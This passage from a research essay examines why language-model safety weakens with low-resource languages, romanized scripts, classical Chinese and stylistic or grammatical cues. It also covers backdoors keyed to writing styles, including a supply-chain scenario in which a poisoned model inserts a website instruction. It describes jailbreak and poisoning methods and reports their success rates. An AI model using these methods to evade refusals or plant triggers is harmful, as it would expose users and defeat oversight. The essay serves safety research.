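A poor translation can turn a harmful request into a harmless or meaningless one. If the model then answers innocently, the attack success rate falls, but the answer looks like a safety failure if the study counts only refusals. Nawal and colleagues couldn't find suitable native speakers to check the translated requests, so they had two judge models check whether each translation preserved the original meaning. When they kept only the Igbo translations that passed the strictest check, the rise in page fetching shrank from 27.5 points to 23.3. Bad translations therefore explain some of the effect but probably not most of it.

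Writing prompts directly in the target language avoids translation errors but makes the comparison with English less exact. *LSR* (Faruna, 2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful prompts in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala. However, the English prompts were direct questions, while many of the others were framed as folklore, history or a scene with a traditional ruler, so the gap cannot be attributed to language alone. Each language had only 14 prompts, and the program that detected refusals searched for English phrases, so it could have counted a refusal written in Igala as compliance. These figures are too unreliable to add much to the larger studies.

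Judge models also have trouble with unfamiliar languages. Nawal and colleagues compared GPT-4o's harm ratings with those of one native speaker each for English, Chinese and Hindi, and found exact agreement on 85%, 81% and 78% of answers. They had no native-speaker ratings for Igbo, Swahili, Lao or Haitian Creole, so they translated answers into English and had them judged again. The label stayed the same between 72% and 95% of the time. This method can't show how much of the disagreement came from the translation and how much from the judge.

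Incoherent answers can distort results more than either problem. In the study by Anyanwu and colleagues, Qwen3 32B refused 1% of the Yoruba requests. Counting every other response as compliance would give a compliance rate of 99%, but native speakers found harmful content in only 1% of its responses, which would make the model look nearly perfect. Neither figure is much evidence about the model's training, because it understood only 8% of what it read.

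*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) reports some of the highest compliance rates published that year. The rates for Qwen2.5-14B were 4.9% in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. The labels came from WildGuard, a guard model (a separate model that classifies prompts or answers as safe or unsafe). The rates are convincing evidence that Qwen seldom refuses in Bashkir or Tajik, but much weaker evidence that it gives useful harmful answers in nine cases out of ten.

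Nawal and colleagues tried to sort non-harmful answers into real refusals and failures to produce a usable answer. For the four small models, refusals made up 70% of these answers to English requests but only 27% to Igbo requests, where 71% were failures. For the commercial models, refusals made up 66% in Igbo. An automated judge did the sorting and no human checked it, but judging errors are unlikely to explain all of a difference this large.

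### Separating script from language

Anyanwu and colleagues cite an average attack success rate of 68% for non-Latin scripts, against 41% for English. The figures come from *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* (Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues, 2025), which tested six models in seven languages. Its automated attacker held five-turn conversations, and an attack counted as successful if any of the answers was unsafe, so the rates are for whole conversations rather than single prompts.

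The 68% average for non-Latin alphabets also leaves out Arabic, which the table lists in that group. Arabic (59.0%), Hindi (65.8%) and Japanese (71.1%) average 65.3%, while the published 68.46% is the average of Hindi and Japanese alone. The more important problem is that no language appears in two scripts. The Latin-alphabet group consists of Spanish, French and German, all European languages with a great deal of online text, so its lower average of 48.7% could have nothing to do with the alphabet.

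Qwen2.5-14B's compliance rates range from 25% to 92% across Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, even though all three are normally written in Cyrillic. Belarusian is closely related to Russian, which models know well, and this probably matters more than the script.

To isolate the effect of script, researchers have to write the same sentences in two scripts. They can easily do this realistically because many speakers of Arabic, Hindi and Bangla type their languages in Latin letters (romanization). Al Ghanim, Almohaimeed and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking LLMs with Arabic Transliteration and Arabizi*, translated 520 harmful prompts into Arabic, converted them to several Latin-letter forms and sorted the responses by hand. Unsafe answers rose from 2.5% in Arabic script to 12.1% in a formal transliteration with GPT-4, and from 0.2% to 2.9% with Claude 3 Sonnet.

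Those rates understate how much GPT-4's refusals weakened, because it misunderstood 29% of the transliterated prompts and merely translated or converted another 23%. Among its refusals and unsafe answers alone, the unsafe share rose from 2.6% to 25%. In one misunderstanding, a model took a question about a bomb to be about an Egyptian desert of that name. At least 14% of Claude's refusals of transliterated prompts cited copyright, which had nothing to do with the requests.

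The best recent evidence comes from *BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, 2026), which gave six models the same Bangla prompts in native script and in Latin letters. The set includes 1,037 harmful requests, which a model should refuse or redirect, and 314 prompts that are merely offensive and should get a useful reply. The offensive prompts are a rough check on whether the model understands what it reads.

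| Model | Complied with harmful requests, % (native, romanized) | Replied appropriately to offensive prompts, % (native, romanized) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 44.2, 53.0 | 84.7, 83.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.3, 29.6 | 76.4, 73.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 37.3, 41.1 | 80.3, 79.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 37.2, 40.5 | 81.5, 85.4 |
| Command A+ | 32.0, 17.8 | 71.0, 25.2 |
| TigerLLM | 39.8, 21.9 | 75.8, 32.8 |

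The average compliance rate falls only slightly, from 35.8% in native script to 34.0% in Latin letters, but that average combines opposite effects. The four models that still replied sensibly to offensive prompts all complied more often with harmful ones, by about five percentage points on average. Command A+ and TigerLLM complied less, apparently because they could no longer read the text. The compliance rates also include mild cases, and only 5% to 22% of responses to harmful requests gave material or direct help. A program produced the romanized text and nobody checked it by hand, so it may differ from what people type.

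One large study seems to contradict this, but it is weak evidence about whether models refuse harmful requests in either script. *IndicJR* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested 12 models in 12 South Asian languages and reports that jailbreak success fell from 75.5% in native script to 41.6% in romanized text. The tasks were harmless. The researchers surrounded Wikipedia passages with typical jailbreak instructions and counted a success whenever the model agreed to follow them. They also required answers in a fixed format and treated malformed ones as abstentions, so a model confused by romanized text would appear safer.

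Script therefore has its own effect, but it is much smaller than the differences between languages. Romanized Arabic and Bangla were the riskier versions for models that could read them, even though they use the Latin alphabet, so the effect isn't simply a difference between Latin and non-Latin letters. Both are unusual ways to spell their languages, at least in formal published text. Ciphers and words drawn in ASCII art are more extreme cases, in which a model has to decode the text before it can respond to the meaning.

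### Classical Chinese

Classical Chinese was the written language of scholars and officials in China until the early twentieth century. An enormous literature survives and educated readers still study it, so it isn't low-resource in the way that Igala is. For a model that knows modern Chinese, it is closer to an archaic register, like biblical English for a model that knows modern English.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the most useful account of why classical Chinese causes trouble. It describes a guard model that Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese security company, runs in front of its customers' AI systems. In the spring of 2026, harmful requests rewritten in classical Chinese were getting past that model. The company's analysis names several features of the register that obscure intent, and harmless examples show how they work.

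Classical Chinese is compressed. Many words are a single character, and writers often leave out subjects and other words that a modern sentence would include, so the reader has to infer who is doing what. Single characters tend to have several meanings, some of which differ from the modern one. For instance, 湯 meant hot water in classical usage but usually means soup today. A filter that searches for a modern word may miss its classical equivalent, or may match a character that means something else in the text.

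Allusion makes the intent of a request even harder to recognize. In a famous poem, the warlord Cao Cao wrote that only Du Kang could relieve his sorrow. Du Kang is the legendary inventor of wine, and his name stands for wine itself. A reader who doesn't know this sees only a man's name. Writers of classical Chinese also used many euphemisms, and they often discussed current events by describing ancient ones, so a request about the present can look like a question about history.

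Ming and colleagues add that the register's cultural prestige lowers scrutiny. This is plausible, but they don't test it separately, and it fits better with the view that models learn to treat certain forms as signs of a harmless request.

This evidence doesn't isolate the effect of register, because the report's definition of the technique requires both classical language and an indirect statement of the harmful purpose. A blunt request in classical Chinese doesn't count, nor does modern Chinese with a few archaic words. The poems had the same problem, because the conversion instructions asked for disguise as well as verse. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Obscure but Effective*, report nearly complete success against six models with automatically optimized prompts in classical Chinese, but their method varied role, setting and metaphor along with the register. A clean test would compare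 blunt and allusive requests in both classical and modern Chinese. If models refused the blunt classical requests as often as the blunt modern ones, the allusions would account for most of the attacks' success.

The guard model also had to learn that classical language is not suspicious in itself. In Sangfor's examples, a dangerous request and an innocent question about safety look almost the same, and one of the harmless texts contains a sensitive term.

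### Compared with verse

Classical Chinese is the closest of these forms to verse, because models have usually been trained on plenty of text in it and the known attacks rely on figurative language. Requests in low-resource languages can be completely explicit, as they were in the Nigerian study, so a rise in harmful answers is harder to attribute to disguise. However, the model may not fully understand the request, which is less of a problem with poems.

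The gaps may also differ in how easily developers can close them. Sangfor's largely automated system taught its guard model to handle classical Chinese in about a day, using examples written by other language models. Over two months it dealt with 14 of 15 new threats this way. The exception was an attack in a low-resource language, which went to human staff after the system failed twice. The models that generate the training examples are weak in such languages, so the shortage of text that creates the gap also makes it harder to close.

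The most important difference is who is affected. Few people write to a chatbot in verse unless they want a poem or are testing it, but tens of millions of people speak Yoruba, and about 250 million speak Bangla. *Script Gap* (2025) examined a health service in India where language models sort messages by urgency, and found that users wrote mainly in romanized text. The models performed 8.6% worse on these messages than on those in native script. Their reasoning often showed that they had understood the symptoms, but they still assigned the wrong urgency. Refusal may therefore be only one of several learned decisions that become less reliable when the writing is unfamiliar.

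People who write this way can get worse protection even when they are not trying to evade safeguards. Kabir and colleagues tested models on 108 prompts drawn from Bangladeshi court records and news reports. In native script, the models responded appropriately to these prompts 54% of the time, compared with 68% to 83% for prompts from the other sources, most of which began as English benchmarks. Safety tests that rely on translated English prompts may therefore miss the harms local users are most likely to meet. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a case in Hausa, reported by Inuwa-Dutse in 2025, in which a model recommended toxic local products as safe for people.

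## The view that models learn form as a cue from ordinary training data

Mismatched generalization occurs because training lacks refusals in a given form. A model could also go wrong because of something its training does contain. If requests in some form are nearly always harmless, the model may learn, without anyone intending it, to treat that form as a sign of harmlessness and answer more readily whenever it appears. Most people who ask for a list or a poem want something innocent, so a model trained on their requests gets thousands of examples of helpful answers to requests in those forms.

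*DeShortcut-Align* (2026) formalizes this idea. A request has an intent, C, and surface features, S, such as its layout and wording. Training fits P(Y | C, S), the probability of a response Y given both, although only C should decide whether the model refuses. Surface features are easier to learn than intent, and the refusals in training data tend to be alike. A model can therefore remove much of its training error by relying on S before it has learned much about C.

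This "cue view" and the "coverage view" (that refusal training covers too few forms) disagree about which forms are risky. Suppose a model trains on 100,000 harmless requests and 1,000 harmful ones, which it learns to refuse. Requests for lists make up 10,000 of the harmless requests and 20 of the harmful ones, while biblical English makes up 10 and 1. (These numbers are invented.) On the coverage view, biblical English is riskier, because the model has seen only one refusal in it. On the cue view, what matters is how a form changes the odds that a request is harmful:

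$$\frac{P(\text{harmful}\mid\text{form})}{P(\text{harmless}\mid\text{form})}=\frac{P(\text{form}\mid\text{harmful})}{P(\text{form}\mid\text{harmless})}\times\frac{P(\text{harmful})}{P(\text{harmless})}$$

For lists, the first factor on the right is 2% divided by 10%, or 0.2, so asking for a list divides the odds of harm by five. For biblical English, it is 0.1% divided by 0.01%, or 10, so the form multiplies the odds of harm by ten and should make the model more cautious. The cue view therefore predicts that common, innocent-looking forms can be risky, as well as rare ones.

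### Sentence patterns and subjects

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, studied whether models link topics to syntactic templates, which are sequences of parts of speech. "Where is Paris located?" has the template adverb, verb, name, past participle. "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" has the same template but is meaningless, and a trained model still answered "France".

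To study this under controlled conditions, the researchers built a dataset from pairs of related names in a database of Wikipedia facts, such as a place and its country or a book and its author. They gave each kind of relation, which they call a domain, its own template, so that template and subject always went together. They then fine-tuned OLMo-2, a family of open models, on 21,606 of these examples, meaning that they trained the existing models further on this smaller dataset. They tested the models with five kinds of wording, shown here for the question about Paris.

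| Wording | How it relates to the original | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Identical | Where is Paris located? |
| Synonym | Same template, similar meaning | Whereabouts is Paris situated? |
| Antonym | Same template, contrary meaning | Where is Paris undefined? |
| Disfluent | Same template, random words | Quickly sit Paris clouded? |
| Paraphrase | New template, same meaning | Can you tell me where to find Paris? |

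They tested each wording in the domain where the model had learned its template, and again with name pairs from another domain. For instance, they put a place and its country into the template for works and their genres. The table gives the share of correct answers in the template's own domain, then in another domain.

| Model | Exact | Synonym | Antonym | Disfluent | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
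| OLMo-2 1B | 0.93, 0.42 | 0.91, 0.40 | 0.90, 0.41 | 0.24, 0.25 | 0.53, 0.44 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.92, 0.51 | 0.91, 0.43 | 0.90, 0.49 | 0.22, 0.27 | 0.75, 0.63 |
| OLMo-2 13B | 0.94, 0.40 | 0.93, 0.42 | 0.93, 0.56 | 0.13, 0.24 | 0.84, 0.50 |

Moving a template to another domain roughly halved accuracy, and larger models did no better. Within a domain, swapping in antonyms hardly changed accuracy, which suggests that the models relied little on what the sentences meant. The published antonym sentences are odd, though. One describes a place as lacking "a superficial detachment" from its country, which is close to a double negative. The nonsense question about Paris isn't typical. The models answered disfluent sentences correctly only 13% to 24% of the time, so they needed more than the right parts of speech in the right order.

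The design also made the models almost certain to rely on templates. The researchers wrote every sentence as a neutral statement that two things are related, so that the words would not give away the domain. This left the template as the main clue to which relation the model should complete. In one test, the model had to finish a sentence saying that the United Kingdom has a fundamental association with something. It answered "England" and was marked wrong because the expected answer was "London", although both are sensible. The experiment shows that models of several sizes can learn a template as a cue when it is useful, but not that they prefer templates to meaning when the meaning is clear.

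Shaib and colleagues also looked for the effect in models they had not fine-tuned, using tasks from FlanV2, a public training collection that words its tasks with fixed templates. On tweet-sentiment questions reworded with synonyms, accuracy fell from 85% with in-domain templates to 48% with cross-domain ones for OLMo-2-7B, and from 69% to 36% for GPT-4o. The method partly causes these drops, because a template counted as in-domain for an item if the model had answered correctly with its exact wording, and as cross-domain if it hadn't. A model will usually do better on a near-copy of a question it got right than on a near-copy of one it got wrong, whatever it has learned about syntax. They also call the GPT-4o results speculative because they can't confirm that GPT-4o was trained on FlanV2.

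### From wrong answers to missing refusals

A template linked to a harmless domain might also weaken refusal. Shaib and colleagues tested this on OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, which refused 40% of 1,000 harmful requests. They added a sentence whose template came from a part of the training data with no refusals. The refusal rate fell to 2.5% when the sentence came before the request and to 12.9% when it came after.

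This is a very large effect, but it may have little to do with syntax. When synonyms replaced the original words, the added sentence kept its template, but the model still refused 35.7% of the requests. It refused nearly the same share, 34.9%, when the sentence was paraphrased in a way that broke the template. If the sequence of parts of speech were the cue, the synonym version should have worked about as well as the exact one. The model seems instead to have responded to particular wording, which could still be a cue learned from ordinary training, but a narrower one than a sentence pattern.

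A second set of templates, from math problems, increased refusals in eight of the ten conditions, to as much as 78.5%, according to the paper's results table. The paper's text instead describes these templates as reducing refusals less severely. The cue view doesn't predict the increase, because math problems are about as harmless as training data gets.

The researchers also added sentences to the requests instead of rewriting them. An added sentence can introduce competing objectives by giving the model a second task, and a model that stops refusing may just be doing the harmless task. Marzyeh Ghassemi, the senior author, calls the underlying problem "a byproduct of how we train models" in MIT's *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable*. Her description fits the synthetic experiment, but the refusal experiment supports it less clearly.

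### Phrases that ask for a style

Xiao and colleagues had GPT-4o cut 2,134 harmful requests from seven benchmarks down to their core intent, using only words from the originals. For example, "create a list of healthy snacks" would lose the style phrase "create a list of" and become "healthy snacks". They gave both versions to 36 models, and for 32 of them, attacks succeeded more often with the style phrase. Success rates rose most for Mistral's models, while those for Llama and Gemma models rose only slightly or fell.

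Two further measurements connect this to training. The first uses attention weights, the numbers that control how much a model draws on each part of the input. The researchers subtracted the average attention to the core intent from the average attention to the style phrase. Attack success tended to rise more in models with a larger difference, with a rank correlation of 0.456. The second uses OLMo's public training data, where two-word sequences were more common if they came from style phrases that had increased attack success.

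The comparison between the two versions is weaker than it looks, because a bare noun phrase is a different request. Someone who types only "healthy snacks" might want a definition, some history or a shop, so a model could reasonably respond with general remarks, whereas "Create a list of healthy snacks" tells it what to produce. A harmful request would then get fewer harmful answers in its short version because it no longer asked for anything specific. Some cuts changed more than style. In the published examples, a question beginning "How can I" became a command, and a demand for detailed instructions lost the word "detailed". The researchers read 100 examples and checked the cuts with a model that tests whether one text follows from another, but a shortened request can follow from the original without asking for the same thing.

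The correlation with attention doesn't show causation either. The 35 models come from only six families, and related models tend to behave alike. Mistral's models were high on both measures and Gemma's were low, so differences between companies' training could produce much of the correlation. The correlation also disappeared on two of the seven benchmarks. The researchers acknowledge a long-running dispute about whether attention weights explain what a model does.

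### Fine-tuning on harmless lists and poems

Xiao and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment is better evidence because they changed the training data and observed the effect. They took 1,000 harmless instructions and made several versions of each, including one that asked for a list, one that asked for a poem and one with no style phrase. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on each version, then tested every copy on harmful requests in all the styles.

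Attack success rose in every combination. This was expected, because earlier work reviewed in *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) shows that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusal in general. But attack success rose most when the training and testing styles matched, which is evidence for a learned cue. The rise was much smaller when the researchers replaced some styled examples with plain ones. Whether the style phrase came first or last made little difference.

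The coverage view does not easily explain this result. Fine-tuning added harmless examples without removing any refusals, so the number of refusals in the training data for each style stayed the same. Yet refusal weakened most in the style of the new examples. The model may have forgotten its earlier training where the new data was most similar, but that is hard to distinguish from learning a cue. The copies also got better at writing in their own style, which may have contributed to the result because a more competent answer is more likely to count as harmful.

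Larger runs, with 10,000 harmless examples per style, show how much the pattern varies. Attack success in the matching style rose in 17 of 18 combinations of model and style. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rise was 28 percentage points for lists, 39 for poems, 34 for news stories and 57 for legal documents. Fine-tuning on news stories raised attack success on the original harmful requests by less than one point, which is what a cue specific to news stories would produce. Fine-tuning on legal documents raised it by 52 points, so in that case most of the damage was general. (The paper's defense, SafeStyle, adds a few refusals in the matching style.)

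The cue these models learned was mostly what the user asked for. Paraphrased requests for a list still raised attack success considerably, even without the training phrase, while requests that shared only the word "create" raised it much less. In the refusal experiment by Shaib and colleagues, by contrast, exact wording mattered most. The poem condition is also limited as evidence about verse, since a model that has become easier to attack when users request a poem will not necessarily be easier to attack when they write one.

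### Common forms and rare ones

In a small controlled test, Xiao and colleagues added the same six style phrases to each of 50 harmful intents and tested all 36 models without any fine-tuning. Attack success rose by an average of 1.5 percentage points for lists, 3.5 for code, 5.1 for legal documents, 10.2 for poems, 13.4 for news stories and 28.7 for Shakespearean English, which few users ever request. This order fits the coverage view better than the cue view, under which lists should be among the riskiest forms because they are familiar and harmless. It doesn't rule out the cue view, because developers may have included many harmful list requests in refusal training, which would cancel the cue.

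In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of grammar by rewriting 100 harmful commands as statements, conditionals, noun phrases, passives and questions in three tenses. A harmless example of a conditional is "If someone wanted to bake bread, how would they do it?" All 16 models were safest or nearly safest with commands and least safe with conditionals. The share of requests that got a harmful answer in at least one of ten tries was 15 to 71 percentage points higher for conditionals than for commands.

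Commands are also the most common form in training. In the public data for three model families, they made up 59% to 87% of the prompts, counting only commands and questions. Yet Klerings and colleagues found that turning a command into a question generally made a harmful answer more likely. This contradicts a simple version of the cue view, in which models trust the most common form most. The ratio given earlier doesn't explain the finding either. In the safety data for two of the families, commands and questions are more evenly balanced than in the rest of the training data, so a question ought to look slightly more suspicious than a command.

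To test the effect of training data directly, the researchers trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which had no refusal training, on three datasets: one with no safety examples, one with safety examples written only as commands, and one with safety examples in a mixture of forms. The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded at least once in ten tries.

| Safety examples | Commands, % | Present-tense questions, % | Conditionals, % |
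|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38 | 69 | 90 |
| Commands only | 0 | 38 | 85 |
| Mixed forms | 23 | 10 | 8 |

The conditional column strongly supports the coverage view. Refusals written as commands barely carried over to conditionals, and adding refusals in other forms fixed most of the problem. The cue view helps explain the command column. With mixed safety examples, commands became the *least* safe form, though the model had still seen some refusals of commands. Klerings and colleagues suggest two reasons: there were fewer of these refusals than before, and the rest of the data still consisted mostly of harmless commands that the model learned to obey. If the safety examples were spread evenly over the forms, only the second reason can explain why commands did worse than conditionals. There was only one training run per dataset, on a tenth of the usual data, and the first row shows that commands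 were already safer before any safety examples were added. The result needs repeating, but it is the closest thing to a direct test of the two views.

The same study shows that a request's form can cause refusal as well as correlate with it. The researchers used a tool that separates a model's internal state into many features, and found one in Gemma 2 2B that is more active on commands. They then strengthened this feature while the model read 97 harmful requests that were not phrased as commands and that it had previously answered, and the model refused all of them. Strengthening randomly chosen features caused refusals only 18% of the time. When the researchers weakened the command feature, the model stopped refusing 23% of the harmful commands, but it gave harmful answers to only 8% of them.

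So this model had learned a surface cue from ordinary training, with no attacker involved, but it was a cue for refusal. The model was more likely to refuse suspicious content when it was phrased as a command. In a separate check on three other models, everyday commands, such as a request for a recipe, did not trigger refusals. Conditionals may get through because they lack this cue for refusal, and not because the model treats them as a sign of harmlessness. The model's visible behavior would be the same under either explanation.

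Klerings and colleagues also checked whether models still recognize harm when the grammar changes. A simple classifier trained on the models' internal states for commands separated harmful requests from harmless ones about 70% of the time in every grammatical form. This result calls for caution because *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that such classifiers often rely on instruction patterns and trigger words. Klerings and colleagues reduced this concern by using harmless requests with the same grammar and similar subjects, but 70% isn't much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

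Among the forms covered earlier, the cue view is most plausible for verse, because models see many harmless poems and requests for them, and probably few harmful ones. It may also apply to classical Chinese, since so much of what survives is literature and history. It explains much less about Igala or Tajik, where a model has seen few requests of any kind and so has had little chance to learn that such requests are harmless. No published experiment seems to have varied the number of harmless requests in verse while holding the number of refusals in verse fixed, which would be the most direct test.

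### Single words, and harmless requests that get refused

If surface features can become cues, some should have the opposite effect and make models refuse harmless requests. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, removed the harmful part of training requests and kept the rest. For example, a request about stealing papers from an office became one about legally retrieving documents from a filing cabinet. Before safety training, a Llama 3 model modified to remove its refusals refused 3.6% of these harmless requests. After safety training on a mixture of harmful and harmless data, it refused 71.4%. The rate was lower, at 45.4%, for looser rewordings, so similarity to the training requests mattered. But in another test, safety training with ordinary harmless data led the same model to refuse 96% of grade-school math problems, which share little with requests about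 theft, so much of the rise was probably general over-refusal.

The way developers write refusals in training data may add to the problem. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separated each refusal into a stock statement of refusal and an explanation, and found that the stock statement contributes significantly to models refusing harmless requests.

The clearest example of a common, harmless-looking cue comes from models that take both images and text. *Safety Mirage* (Chen, Yao et al., 2025) examined a public dataset for safety training and found that one ordinary word began more than 80% of the questions the model should answer, while another word appeared only in requests it should refuse. A model fine-tuned on this data answered almost none of the harmful requests as originally written. It answered 29% when the researchers rephrased each request once to begin with the word common in answerable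 questions, and nearly 90% with repeated rephrasing. Rephrasing without that word remained ineffective, so neither the extra attempts nor the change of wording explains the rise. Starting harmless requests with the word found only in refused requests often made the model refuse them.

The cue view predicts this result. The opening word is one of the most familiar in English, and its effect matches a measurable imbalance in the training data. But the imbalance was extreme, and the model was small and fine-tuned on a single safety dataset, so the result is better evidence that this can happen than that it usually does. Chen and colleagues compare the word to a backdoor trigger because the model had learned to associate it with answering, much as it would have if an attacker had tampered with the data.

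## The view that form is a key an attacker can plant

In the image-and-text dataset that Chen and colleagues examined, one ordinary word became a cue because of an unnoticed imbalance in the questions. An attacker can create such an imbalance on purpose by adding training examples in which a chosen form always appears with a chosen output, so that the form works like a key to that output.

### How a model learns a backdoor

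Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, to reduce its loss, which measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones. To plant a backdoor, an attacker has the model train on clean and poisoned examples together. Jiali Wei, Ming Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers*, write the objective as

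$$\theta_{\text{bd}}=\arg\min_{\theta}\Big[(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{clean}}\big[L(f_\theta(x),y)\big]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{poisoned}}\big[L(f_\theta(\hat{x}),y^{t})\big]\Big]$$

Here f with parameters θ is the model, L is the loss, x is an ordinary input and y is its proper output. The poisoned input x̂ is a text rewritten in the trigger form, and yᵗ is the output the attacker wants for it. The clean term preserves the model's ordinary behavior, the poisoned term trains in the backdoor, and α sets the balance between them. If the attacker can only add examples to a dataset and every example counts equally, α is the poisoned share of the data. An attacker who runs the training can set α freely.

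A small α can be enough because the two terms need not conflict. Suppose the model sorts film reviews into favorable and unfavorable, and the attacker wants it to call every review in biblical English favorable. The clean reviews contain almost no biblical English, so they barely constrain how the model treats it, and the model can satisfy the poisoned term with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. A common form would make a worse trigger, because clean unfavorable reviews in that form would train the model to call them unfavorable.

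Early text backdoors used an inserted word such as "cf", or a fixed sentence about having watched a film, as the trigger. These triggers stand out, and deleting them keeps the backdoor from activating. A form is spread across the word choice and word order of the whole text, so there is no single piece to delete, and a text rewritten in that form can read naturally. Researchers now treat forms as standard triggers. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), for example, lists textual style and syntactic patterns alongside inserted words.

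### Experiments on classifiers

In *Hidden Killer*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2021) used a sentence structure as the trigger, with a subordinate clause first, then a comma and the main clause. Their paraphrasing software turned "There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" into "When you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure". They chose this structure because, among those the software handled well, it was the rarest in the training data, at 0.01% of the film-review sentences.

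They rewrote 20% of the training examples this way and gave them the target label. With BERT, a small language model from 2018, the trigger success rate was 98.2% for film reviews, 99.2% for offensive language and 99.9% for news topics. Accuracy on ordinary film reviews fell only from 92.2% to 90.9%. In a variant with 30% poisoned data, the trigger still worked on at least 91.5% of inputs containing it after further training on clean data. But even 20% of the film-review data is nearly 1,400 sentences, far more than an outside contributor would normally control.

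The researchers also compared six templates on film reviews. Success rose from 88.9% for the most common template, which 32% of ordinary training sentences share, to 96.9% for the rarest. This increase is expected given the objective, but the success rate for the common template seems too high. If the model had simply learned to call every sentence with that template favorable, it would also have misclassified most of the unfavorable ordinary sentences that share it. Assuming that half the reviews are unfavorable, its ordinary accuracy should have dropped by about 14 percentage points, but it was only four points lower than with the rarest template. The model must have distinguished paraphrased sentences from ordinary ones with the same structure, probably by other traces that the software left. High success rates in this experiment are therefore not evidence about syntax alone.

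For the backdoor attacks in *Mind the Style of Text!*, Qi and colleagues used whole styles as triggers. They first measured how accurately BERT could learn to distinguish original film reviews from rewrites in each style.

| Style | Accuracy at recognizing the style, % | Trigger success, % |
|---|---|---|
| Bible | 94.7 | 94.7 |
| Poetry | 93.1 | 91.6 |
| Shakespeare | 92.6 | 91.9 |
| Lyrics | 92.6 | 91.5 |
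| Tweets | 78.4 | 72.3 |

Tweets did worst, probably because film reviews already resemble them. The Bible style, chosen for the main tests, succeeded between 90% and 98% of the time across three models and three tasks. The styles easiest to recognize made the best triggers. These results also support a premise of the cue view, that models can pick up a form as a feature in its own right.

The success rates are less impressive than they look for two reasons. Rewrites from the same style-transfer software also caused errors in unpoisoned classifiers, often because the rewriting changed the sentiment, so some of the successes attributed to the planted trigger may be ordinary errors. The rewrites also contain telltale words. One turns a "stunning lyrical work" into "a mighty work of the lord", and a classifier could rely heavily on "lord" without learning anything about style in general.

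Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attack on NLP Models via Linguistic Style Manipulation*, tried to remove this dependence on words. Their attack, LISM, paraphrases each sentence separately, so the poisoned texts share a style but almost no words or phrases. They report that it worked on five model architectures and three security-related tasks, with three trigger styles.

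### Poisoning that leaves the labels correct

In the experiments by Qi and colleagues, many poisoned examples had wrong labels, such as an unfavorable review marked as favorable, which a careful checker might catch. *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (You, Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) reports an attack that used no wrong labels. The researchers had a language model write favorable reviews in a chosen style and labelled them, correctly, as favorable. To use the trigger, they rewrote unfavorable reviews in the same style.

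A model may learn to use the style of the poisoned reviews even though their content already explains their labels, because the style predicts the labels too. If the model gives enough weight to the style, it classifies an unfavorable review in biblical English as favorable. With poisoned reviews equal to 1% of the training set, or about 70 reviews, the Bible style succeeded 92% of the time. The older style-transfer software succeeded only 19% of the time with the same style and number of poisoned reviews, and the *Hidden Killer* method succeeded 27% of the time.

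The result depends heavily on the style. Tweets written by the same language model succeeded only 26% of the time. The published example of a biblical review starts with "Lo", so a few archaic words may again explain much of the success. *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (You and Lowd, 2025) acknowledges that broad styles bring their own vocabulary, such as "behold" or hashtags. It replaces the whole style with a single trait, for example contemporary, informal language with internet slang. This trait succeeded 97.3% of the time on film reviews when 5% of the data was poisoned.

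You and Lowd also tested whether people could spot the poisoned texts. Their annotators missed 64% of the texts with the single trait, 54% of those in full tweet style and 38% of those with a rearranged sentence structure. The last figure is hard to reconcile with *Hidden Killer*, where annotators could barely pick out the rearranged sentences. The two studies used different annotators and tests, so neither settles how conspicuous such sentences are. Many are clumsy, though. You and Lowd give the example of a dismissive remark about a routine, harmless film that became "If it's routine, it's not there", losing most of its meaning.

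Correct labels also make it harder to distinguish a backdoor from a cue learned by accident. If the members of an online forum wrote mock-biblical reviews and liked every film, their reviews could have the same effect on a model without an attacker. The mechanism is the same in both cases, and only intent makes one of them a backdoor. An investigator with the full training data might still be unable to tell which it was.

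### Planted styles in models that write text

A model that writes text has no label to flip, so the attacker has to plant a different kind of output. Jiali Wei and colleagues used an instruction to visit a website. The poisoned model gives its normal, helpful answer, and it adds this instruction only if the input is in the trigger style. They tested seven models and six styles: biblical, poetic, Shakespearean, informal, legal and a step-by-step style they call "structure".

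Their scenario is a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker tampers with a component the victim gets from someone else. The attacker publishes a poisoned model on a public platform, and a company adopts it to summarize support tickets and draft replies. The attacker then submits a ticket with a few sentences in biblical English. The model puts the planted sentence into a draft, and an employee sends it to a customer or saves it in a knowledge base, where it can reach people who never saw the ticket. The attacker doesn't need access to the company's systems and doesn't have to know in advance which company will use the model.

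The researchers fine-tuned four of the seven models on general instructions, then tested them on 200 support tickets, a kind of text that was not in the fine-tuning data. The table gives the lowest and highest results across the four models. False activation is the share of ordinary tickets that produced the planted sentence.

| Trigger style | Trigger success, % | False activation, % |
|---|---|---|
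| Bible | 97.0 to 100 | 1.0 to 2.5 |
| Shakespeare | 94.0 to 98.5 | 0.5 to 3.5 |
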